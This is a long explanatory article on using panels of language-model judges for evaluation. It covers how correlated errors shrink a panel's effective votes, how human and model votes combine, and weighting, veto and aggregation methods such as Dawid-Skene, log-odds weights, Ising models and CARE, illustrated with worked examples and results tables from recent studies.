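The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. For the last row, Kohli simulated judges that kept their own error patterns but voted independently. The simulation accounted for shared difficulty by sorting items into three bands by how much people disagreed. This is imperfect because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. With ten bands, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, up from 6.8% with three, but most of the gap remained on every dataset.

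On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had voted independently, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether the judges are all correct or all wrong.

If a panel disagrees less than independent judges would, its judges may share errors, and this warning sign can be checked without reference labels. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on about 4% of items, but the panel in Kohli's test was unanimous on 32%. Easy items and unequal judges can also produce this pattern, so it is only a hint of shared errors. Disagreement was a useful signal on MNLI, where at least one judge dissented on 251 of the 280 items the panel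 got wrong.

Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. All nine judges disagreed with the reference label on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of these were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people chose the panel's answer. When a reference label is doubtful, every judge that disagrees with it is counted as wrong, which inflates the measured correlation between the judges' errors. But doubtful labels can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

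### Model families and step-by-step reasoning

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. On MNLI, the error correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between families, and the highest was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two same-family pairs are weak evidence about families in general, and the gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger on RewardBench (0.109, compared with 0.047 on MNLI). Still, when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, below the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the original average correlation.

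The lowest correlation in the panel was 0.161, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. An evaluator who wants judges that make different errors has to measure those errors, because the company behind a model is a poor guide to them.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers had almost no effect.

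### Three weighting methods

Kohli also tested whether three ways of weighting votes could make up for the shared errors. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. The second method weights judges by their accuracy on items with reference labels, and the third gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
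|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights never closed more than 11% of the gap between the accuracy of a simple majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. Correlation weights closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

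The result for accuracy weights was almost inevitable because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. The four heaviest votes could therefore never outweigh the other five, and the weights could do little except break ties. A method that makes the weights more unequal, or one that models the dependence between judges directly, could give a different result.

### Are people more independent?

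Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The same formula gives an average correlation between people's errors of only about 0.08 to 0.16. These estimates are the main evidence that human raters add something that more models do not, but they have a serious weakness.

To make the estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each item, so each simulated rater was a mix of people across items rather than one person with lasting habits. A real rater might always be reluctant to call two statements contradictory, and several raters recruited from one company might share that reluctance. A panel of such raters could be worth fewer votes than the estimate suggests, but we can't tell from the pooled labels how many fewer.

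Part of the human advantage may also come from carelessness. Two people are unlikely to slip on the same item, so careless errors lower the correlation between judges and raise the effective number of votes, as the coin-flipping judge does. Whether human votes improve a panel of models depends on their accuracy as well as their independence.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Nine models are a small sample, but much larger studies also find shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and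 13%.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. On HELM, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. Family mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6, compared with about 1.4 for the same increase in accuracy.

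Models from different companies can also be very similar. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

These percentages do not translate directly into effective votes for pairwise comparisons. If ties are not allowed, a comparison has only one wrong verdict, so two wrong judges always agree, and what matters is how often they are wrong together. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to this. It compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the overlap in mistakes grew with capability, even though they compared each model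 only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Harder questions did not explain the trend.

Both studies had models answer questions rather than judge outputs. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. That estimate may be too high, because an odd human rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction.

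Shared errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for the other models. Each key inflated the scores of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as right when they matched errors in the key. It also scored models too low if they were more accurate than the model that supplied the key. A panel of similar judges would repeat these distortions, which would make a misleading win rate look well supported.

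### Why a panel can beat the average judge and lose to the best

These results seem to conflict with studies in which panels do well. They are compatible because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. On MNLI, the average judge in Kohli's panel was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's 72.0% was a real improvement over a judge picked at random. Here is an invented case with three judges and 100 items:

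| Who is right | Items | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | Right |
| A and B | 10 | Right |
| A and C | 10 | Right |
| B and C | 2 | Right |
| Only A | 12 | Wrong |
| Nobody | 6 | Wrong |

Judge A is right on 92 items, and B and C are right on 72 each, for an average of about 79. The majority vote is right on 82. Voting removes the mistakes that only B or only C makes, but on 12 items B and C make the same mistake and outvote A, which is right. They correct A's mistakes on only two items.

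The real panel showed a similar effect on MNLI, where dropping any one of six judges raised the majority's accuracy. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often voted for the same wrong answer.

Even so, a panel is a reasonable safeguard against picking a poor judge when reference labels are scarce, because an evaluator needs those labels to find the best one. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked third there at 68.3%, was the most accurate on SNLI. With 200 labeled items, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two judges like these is about seven points, as large as the whole range among the nine judges on MNLI.

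### Do newer judges change the picture?

The models in Kohli's panel are no longer current, but tests of newer ones suggest the same conclusion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments of single outputs against written criteria. They also tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Because their design is so different, these models might make different errors from the LLMs.

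Extra model judges add little information when they repeat the errors of judges already on the panel. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors on multi-level rating scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. Taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

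Some of these errors may again come from problems with the labels. Most of Jev's confident errors fell on items where the human raters disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Shared training is another possible cause, since some of the Decider's training labels came from an OpenAI model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. The study did not include the companies' flagship models, so the strongest judges could still differ more.

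Newer judges do disagree on some tasks, but that is not necessarily an advantage. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, to compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The models agreed little with one another, but even the most stable ones changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so much of their disagreement may be noise. After training on the benchmark's human preferences, the much smaller Qwen3-8B predicted human choices better than any of the eight.

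## What happens when human and model votes are counted together?

If every vote counts equally, the group with the most votes or the most uniform opinions tends to decide the result, whether or not it is more accurate. Models are cheap to add and often agree with each other, so they can easily outvote the people on a mixed panel.

Suppose three people and four models compare pairs of outputs. Each person picks the better output 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each model is right 75% of the time, but all four always vote alike. If all seven votes count equally, the models always form a majority, so the people's votes never change the result and the panel is right 75% of the time. A majority vote of the three people alone would be right 78.4% of the time, so adding the models makes the panel less accurate, even though each model is more accurate than each person.

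The evaluator can instead count the four models as one vote. Two-to-two ties are then possible. Accuracy rises to 80.0% if a coin toss settles them and to 81.6% if they go to the models' side. Under the second rule, the models' choice stands unless all three people disagree with it. The panel is therefore right when the models are right and at least one person agrees (0.75 × 0.973, or 73.0% of items), or when the models are wrong and all three people are right (0.25 × 0.343, or 8.6%).

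Four models that never disagree are an extreme case, but real panels can come close. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points, the other two gave 6 to 8, and 22 of the models sided with the higher marks. An equal vote would turn the examiners' two-to-one split into 24 votes against one, with no way to tell whether the models had judged the essays better or just shared a grading habit.

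### Log-odds weights

The rule that reaches 81.6% is an example of a general result. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that if judges vote independently, no rule is right more often than a weighted vote in which each judge has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the judge's probability of being right. This is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

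The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favor by p / (1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same quantity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the example, each person has a weight of 0.85 and the bloc of models has a weight of 1.10. The models and one person total 1.95, so they outvote the other two people, who total 1.69. Three people total 2.54, so they outvote the models.

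The models' weight doesn't need to be exact, because any value between 0.85 and 2.54 gives the same verdict on every item in this panel. That range corresponds to model accuracies from 70% to about 93%. The models' vote would never change the result if their accuracy were below 70%, and they should decide alone if it were above about 93%.

The independence assumption matters much more. An evaluator who gives each of the four models its own weight of 1.10 counts the same evidence four times. The models' combined weight is then 4.39, so they always outvote the people, and accuracy falls back to 75.0%.

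People and models may also make more errors on the same items. Suppose half the items are easy, with each person right 90% of the time and the models 95%, and half are hard, with figures of 50% and 55%. Every judge has the same overall accuracy as before, but the weighted panel is now right only about 76% of the time, barely more than the models alone.

The formula also assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever verdict is correct. That assumption failed when Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 laypeople and four models whether photographs of the kind used as evidence in consumer disputes were real or AI-generated. The models never called a real photograph fake, so a model's vote for "fake" was close to proof. But they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the strongest image generators, so a vote for "real" was weak evidence. A single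 weight per judge cannot capture this difference. The same problem arises in pairwise comparison if a judge favors long answers, because its vote for the shorter answer is then the stronger evidence.

Tan and colleagues also found that the four models' errors were strongly correlated with each other but largely uncorrelated with people's errors. In this study at least, a human vote added information that another model's vote would not.

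### Mixed crowds judging headlines

The most detailed test of mixed voting is in *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025). Abels and Lenaerts reused an earlier experiment in which people rated how likely news headlines were to be real. Half of the headlines were genuine, and the experimenters had altered the other half by swapping demographic groups, such as "men" and "women". Abels and Lenaerts had 18 models rate the same headlines on the same five-point scale, then formed groups of 2 to 16 members made up of people, models or both.

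They combined the ratings in three ways. The first was a simple average. The second gave each member a fixed weight, learned from headlines with known answers. The third learned weights that could differ between headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. They always tested the weights on headlines they had not used to learn them. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight. "Selected" models are those with the highest scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

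| Group | Simple average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Selected models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and selected models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Under simple averaging, mixed groups outperformed all-human and all-model groups only with selected models. With random models, the mixed group did slightly worse than the models alone, and with fixed weights it only matched them. The paper concludes more broadly that mixed groups did better under both simple and weighted averaging. GPT-4o alone was right 72.1% of the time, more often than any simple average in the table.

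Adding people to groups of models helped because people's mistakes were more varied. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with Yule's Q, which is 0 when two judges' errors are independent and approaches 1 when they make mistakes on the same items. Q averaged 0.86 within groups of models, 0.39 within groups of people and 0.55 within mixed groups. A simple average of randomly chosen models therefore stopped improving after about four members. When they added models from highest to lowest MMLU score, larger groups did worse, since each new model was similar to the earlier ones but weaker. Groups of people kept improving as they grew.

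Varied mistakes are useful only if the evaluator can tell whose votes to trust. The average person was right 55% of the time, compared with 61% for the average model. Weighting each judge's votes by topic raised the accuracy of groups of people by nearly 14 points but raised the accuracy of groups of randomly chosen models by only 5, probably because some people were good at one topic and poor at another. Learning such weights requires each person to judge many items with known answers, so it would not work on a public leaderboard where most visitors vote only a few times.

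The results for bias are similar. Abels and Lenaerts compared how readily judges believed the same kind of news about different groups. On genuine headlines, models on average rated good news about White people as more likely than good news about African Americans, by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.17 for the average of a group of people and 0.21 for a mixed group, so adding people barely helped. Weights that varied by topic reduced the gap to 0.14 for random models, 0.08 for people and 0.05 for the mixed group. Simple averaging removes scattered errors but not a shared bias, which it can make easier to see. On altered headlines about gender, for example, fewer than half of the models were significantly biased, but the average of their ratings was.

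### Adding model votes to crowd labels

The models outvote the people in the seven-vote example, but when a good model joins a large crowd of unreliable workers, the workers outvote the model. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 online workers sorted 3,177 pieces of research abstracts into five categories, such as "method" or "finding", and a biomedical expert supplied the reference labels. GPT-4 alone was right 83.6% of the time, while majority votes of 20 workers were right only 44% to 48% of the time, depending on the interface. The best worker-only result was 81.5%, which the researchers reached after dropping poor workers and estimating the reliability of the rest.

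The researchers then treated GPT-4 as one more worker. They tried eight aggregation rules with each of two worker interfaces, and only 2 of the 16 combinations were more accurate than GPT-4 alone, at 87.5% and 87.0%. Both used rules that estimate each worker's reliability from the votes. The crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognizing findings but worse at the other four categories, so combining their votes could improve accuracy. But accuracy generally fell as more workers were added. The researchers also identified the two successful combinations by comparing results with expert labels, so an evaluator without such labels would not have known which combination to use.

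In *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, Li (2024) added votes from an early ChatGPT model and from Vicuna, a weaker open model, to existing crowd labels. In one dataset, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The other six were quizzes of about 20 to 36 questions. On the sentence task, a majority vote of ten workers was right 91.9% of the time, and Vicuna was right 73.9% at each of three randomness settings. Adding one Vicuna vote reduced the majority's accuracy to 90.0%, and adding three reduced it to 85.6%. Vicuna's votes did not improve the majority vote on any of the seven datasets.

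Adding ChatGPT's votes often improved accuracy, but the gain depended on how many people were voting. On a quiz about Chinese vocabulary, ChatGPT was right at least 92% of the time at every setting, while the majority vote of about 50 workers was right on 62.5% of questions. Three ChatGPT votes raised that to only 70.8%. When Li kept just five random workers per question, their majority was right 46.1% of the time, and the same three votes raised it to 89.7%. The smaller panel ended up more accurate because ChatGPT's votes made up a larger share of the total. Equal voting sets each group's influence by its size, which usually reflects cost and convenience.

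A mixed group can still be the best option when its members are competent and make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that such groups did best at diagnosing written medical cases. A diagnosis has a correct answer, though, which a choice between two chatbot replies often lacks.

### Direct tests on AI outputs

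There are very few direct tests of mixed voting on comparisons of AI outputs, and possibly none that pool human and model votes and score the result against an independent standard. The data-analysis study by Sun and colleagues collected human and model votes on the same comparisons but never pooled them. With one person, three models and no judge allowed to call a tie, at least two models always agree, so if all votes had counted equally, the person could have forced a draw but never reversed the models' majority.

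Judges can also talk to each other before they vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes groups of one person and two model judges who watched a debate and then discussed it. Some judges began with a well-grounded view of the question and others with a mistaken one. Over the debate and the discussion, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among people who began with a well-grounded view and from 33% to 42% among people who began with a mistaken one. Discussion did not change the models' accuracy, and their confidence stayed high. Discussion also makes the final votes depend on each other, so an evaluator can't combine them with log-odds weights as if they were independent evidence.

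### Unanimity and vetoes

A panel can use thresholds other than a majority. In the seven-vote example, the best rule lets the three people overturn the models' verdict only if they all agree. A stricter or looser threshold makes sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as when a company reviewing AI-written code would rather reject a good program than accept a faulty one.

Nearly all the evidence on these thresholds comes from panels of models that judge each output as pass or fail. Pairwise comparisons lack the built-in asymmetry between passing and failing, but an evaluator can create one. For instance, a company might replace its current chatbot only if every judge prefers the new one.

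Under unanimity, an output passes only if every judge approves it. Suppose three judges each approve 95% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. If their errors were independent, they would unanimously approve 86% of good outputs and 22% of bad ones. If they always voted the same way, the figures would stay at 95% and 60%.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested juries of one to six open models on 492 database queries written by AI. A jury approved a query only if every member did. They ran each query on ten databases to check whether it was correct. Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three approved somewhat fewer wrong queries and still approved almost all the correct ones. Juries of four or five approved few wrong queries but also rejected many more correct ones. Juries that included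 the two strongest models tended to do best. The study did not test majority voting, so it can't show whether unanimity was the better rule.

A rule that lets any one judge reject an output can quickly become too strict. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a solution failed if any of 16 sampled judgments was negative. In most settings, this rule rejected more good solutions than the study's limit allowed.

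A veto can also protect a minority that has noticed a real problem. The three judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) checked claims against evidence that sometimes conflicted. In one test, the majority wrongly declared 27 of the claims with conflicting evidence to be supported or refuted. On 13 of them, the outvoted judge had declined to take a side. A veto by one judge could have blocked those errors but not the other 14, on which all three judges made the same mistake. When any judge who saw conflicting evidence could block a verdict, the panel caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on clear-cut claims was 67%, compared with 78% for a direct verdict.

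### Judges that rarely reject bad outputs

A veto is most useful when judges approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) documented this tendency in 14 models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because so little of the feedback was invalid.

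Jain and colleagues estimated the share of each model's feedback that was valid. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 points. A majority of 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, mainly because many judgments were missing or in the wrong format. After the researchers repaired most of these, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges objected, reduced it to 2.8 points.

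Even so, the veto caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for the majority. Its estimates were accurate because its mistakes nearly canceled out. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto wrongly passes about 5 items in 100 and wrongly rejects about 4. If 30% were invalid and the judges' error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly pass about 21 items in 100, wrongly reject about 3, and overstate the valid share by about 18 points. A veto tuned on good systems can therefore overstate the quality of a bad one. Setting the number of votes needed for a veto also required human labels. No veto could have caught all the invalid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously approved about a quarter of it.

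The researchers' second remedy was a statistical correction. If g is the true share of valid outputs, a is the share of valid outputs that a judge approves and b is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects, the judge's overall approval rate is

P = ga + (1 − g)(1 − b).

Solving for g gives

g = (P − 1 + b) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid outputs (a = 0.96) and rejects 25% of invalid ones (b = 0.25). It will approve 93.9% of outputs from a system whose outputs are 90% valid, and 85.5% from one whose outputs are 50% valid. The 40-point difference in validity shrinks to about 8 points in approval. The formula restores the difference, but it also multiplies any error in the approval rate by nearly five.

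Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities for all judges and systems at once, using the human labels to anchor them. With no labeled systems, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. One labeled system made the method about as accurate as the veto, and five reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2 points is an average over tests with one held-out system each, while the veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six results, so the method's true advantage is probably smaller than the 1.6-point difference. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient with every system, which would be false if a judge favored outputs from its own model family.

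Model judges sometimes reject good work, especially in close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) used seven judges to check code. When the vote was not close, the panel rejected 7.5% of the correct programs and accepted 39.1% of the faulty ones. When it was close, those rates rose to 33.7% and 53.6%. A stricter threshold would catch more faulty programs but reject even more correct ones. The panel had more strict judges than lenient ones, which may explain the pattern, and a different set of seven could lean the other way.

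### Whether errors cluster on good or bad items

The best threshold also depends on whether judges make the same mistakes on good outputs, bad outputs or both. In the table, five judges each approve 80% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones. The table shows how many outputs of each kind pass if the judges vote independently on that kind, and how many pass if they always vote alike.

| Approvals required | Good outputs, independent votes | Good outputs, identical votes | Bad outputs, independent votes | Bad outputs, identical votes |
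|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 80% | 76.3% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 25% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 80% | 0.1% | 25% |

If the judges vote alike only on bad outputs, a stricter threshold doesn't block any more of them. A quarter pass under any rule, so the evaluator should require just one approval, which lets nearly all the good outputs through. If the judges vote alike only on good outputs, unanimity is best, because it blocks almost all the bad outputs and rejects no more good ones than a looser rule would. Real panels fall between these extremes.

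In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) worked out the general case and tested it on 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated each judge's error rates and the correlations between judges on half of the items, used these estimates to choose a threshold, and measured the panel's weighted errors on the other half. They varied the weight of accepting a bad item from a quarter to four times that of rejecting a good one.

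Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on the paper's scale. Choosing the threshold from the judges' error rates and the relative severity of each mistake, as if the judges were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Accounting for shared errors reduced it further, to 50.77, and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. About 82% of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake was worse, which doesn't require measuring correlation. Shared errors may have added so little partly because they were about equally common on good and bad items. For models from different families, the estimated correlations averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although individual pairs could differ more.

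Repeated votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes hardly reduced the loss from mistakes. An evaluator who samples a model three times should therefore count the result as one vote.

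## Can better weighting correct for errors that judges share?

Better weighting can limit the damage from shared errors, but it can't fix a mistake that nearly all the judges make. Several methods that model the links between judges have beaten equal voting in tests. Each assumes that a particular pattern in the votes reflects quality, and an evaluator needs labels from outside the panel to check that assumption.

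### How Dawid-Skene can favor a bloc

Log-odds weights require each judge's accuracy, which an evaluator without reference labels doesn't know. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the judges' accuracy and the verdicts together. A common version works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional verdict.
2. Compare each judge's votes with the provisional verdicts to estimate how often the judge errs when A is better and when B is better.
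3. Weight the votes by these error rates and calculate a new probability for each verdict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If judges err independently, a careless judge often ends up in the minority and loses weight, which improves the verdicts. But if several models share the same errors, they can outvote the human judges, who then lose weight even when they are right.

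Suppose a panel has three people, who are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and two models, which are each right 75% of the time but always vote alike. As in the seven-vote example, the models' answer should win unless all three people oppose it. A simple majority vote follows that rule here, so the panel is right 81.6% of the time.

Dawid-Skene makes this panel worse. The models vote with the majority on 89% of items and each person on 71%, so the first round overrates the models' accuracy by 14 points and the people's by less than one. The resulting weights are 2.13 for each model and 0.88 for each person. Together the models outweigh the three people by 4.26 to 2.63, so they decide every item however the people vote. In later rounds the models' estimated accuracy rises to 100%, while each person's falls to 60%, which is how often a person agrees with the models. The final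 verdicts are right 75% of the time.

Starting the procedure from the correct verdicts wouldn't help. If errors are independent, the most likely explanation for two judges always agreeing is that both are always right, so the procedure still ends up at the same result.

Real models rarely agree so completely, and the method sometimes helps. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested it on six sets of two-way judgments with panels of small open models. It beat a simple majority vote on three, by up to 10.5 points. But on two sets of comparisons between chatbot answers, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

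### Modeling the links between judges

Another approach is to drop the independence assumption and estimate how the judges' votes are linked. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. Let J(j) be 1 if judge j votes for A and 0 if the judge votes for B, and let y be the output that is really better. The probability of a set of votes is

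P(votes | y) = exp[Σ h(j, y) J(j) + Σ W(j, k, y) J(j) J(k)] / Z(y).

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. A judge with a higher h is more likely to vote for A. W is positive if two judges vote for A together more often than their individual tendencies would predict. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every W is zero, the judges' votes are independent.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is better are

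b + Σ [h(j, A) − h(j, B)] J(j) + Σ [W(j, k, A) − W(j, k, B)] J(j) J(k),

where b is the same for every set of votes. If the links between judges don't depend on which output is better, the W terms cancel and leave a weighted vote. The links still affect the weights. In the five-judge panel above, the correct weights would give the two models a combined 1.10, the weight of a single model, and accuracy would return to 81.6%.

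If the links depend on which output is better, the best rule must also include the pair terms. For example, two models might rarely both vote for A unless A is padded and is the worse output. Their joint vote for A is then weaker evidence than their separate records suggest, and a negative pair term corrects for this.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also analyze an extreme case in which each judge votes for A half the time whichever output is better, so a single vote gives no information about which one is. But the judges split about evenly when B is better and lean heavily to one side or the other when A is better. With enough judges, a lopsided vote in either direction is an almost perfect sign that A is better. A rule that assumes the judges are independent gives every vote a weight of zero, so it always picks whichever verdict is more common overall.

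Pair terms probably matter more for pass-or-fail judgments than for pairwise comparisons. If a coin toss decides which output is labeled A, the links between judges must be the same whether A or B is better, and the pair terms disappear. The pair terms can remain if A is always the same system, such as one that writes longer answers.

### A reversed verdict and three tests

Ignoring links between judges can reverse a verdict even if the evaluator knows each judge's error rates exactly. In an example from the same paper, judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike and judge 2 tends to oppose them. Suppose judge 1 votes for B while judges 2 and 3 vote for A. Treating the votes as independent gives a 96.8% probability that A is better. The correct probability is 3.8%, because this combination of votes occurs on 0.48% of items where B is better and only 0.02% of items where A is better.

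The example is contrived, since judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong and the combination occurs on only about one item in 400. Across all eight combinations of votes, ignoring the links lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

The gains were larger on real data. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The researchers fitted each rule to the votes without using labels, then measured its accuracy.

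| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weights that assume independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same links for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, links depend on the label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Ordinary weights added one to three points to a simple majority, and the fuller Ising model added eight to ten. The comparison leaves out the best single judge, so the panel might still have been worse than its best member. In all three tasks, every judge was a model and judged one text at a time.

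This method needs labels when the panel is small. Three judges can produce only eight combinations of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Even the simpler Ising model has ten unknowns for three judges, so many different sets of values would fit the votes equally well.

### Separating quality from style

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, treats shared errors as the effect of hidden confounders. A confounder is something other than quality, such as length or formatting, that influences many judges at once.

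CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, first measures how closely each pair of judges' scores move together after accounting for the other judges. It separates these relationships into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden influences on many of them. It assumes that the strongest hidden influence is quality and weights each judge by how strongly they respond to it.

CARE-Tensor, designed for two-way judgments, sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. It estimates the typical scores for good and bad items, with and without the confounder, from how the groups' scores vary together. It can then calculate the probability that a given item is good.

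Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Five of their datasets contain human choices between two texts:

| Accuracy | Chatbot Arena | PKU, better answer | PKU, safer answer | SHP | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Average score | 55.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
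| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the simple majority and the average on all five datasets. CARE-SVD did best on Chatbot Arena but fell eight points below the majority on SHP, so an evaluator would need labels to choose between the versions. The researchers also used labels from a reserved 15% of the data to choose the method's settings. The majority was barely better than chance on Chatbot Arena, and it is unclear how much CARE would improve a panel of stronger judges.

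The paper's headline result comes from UltraFeedback, where judges rate single answers on a numerical scale. CARE-SVD reduced error there by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, which is a crude way to combine scores, but by only about 9% compared with a simple average. UltraFeedback's reference scores also come partly from GPT-4, so a method can score well by reproducing GPT-4's preferences.

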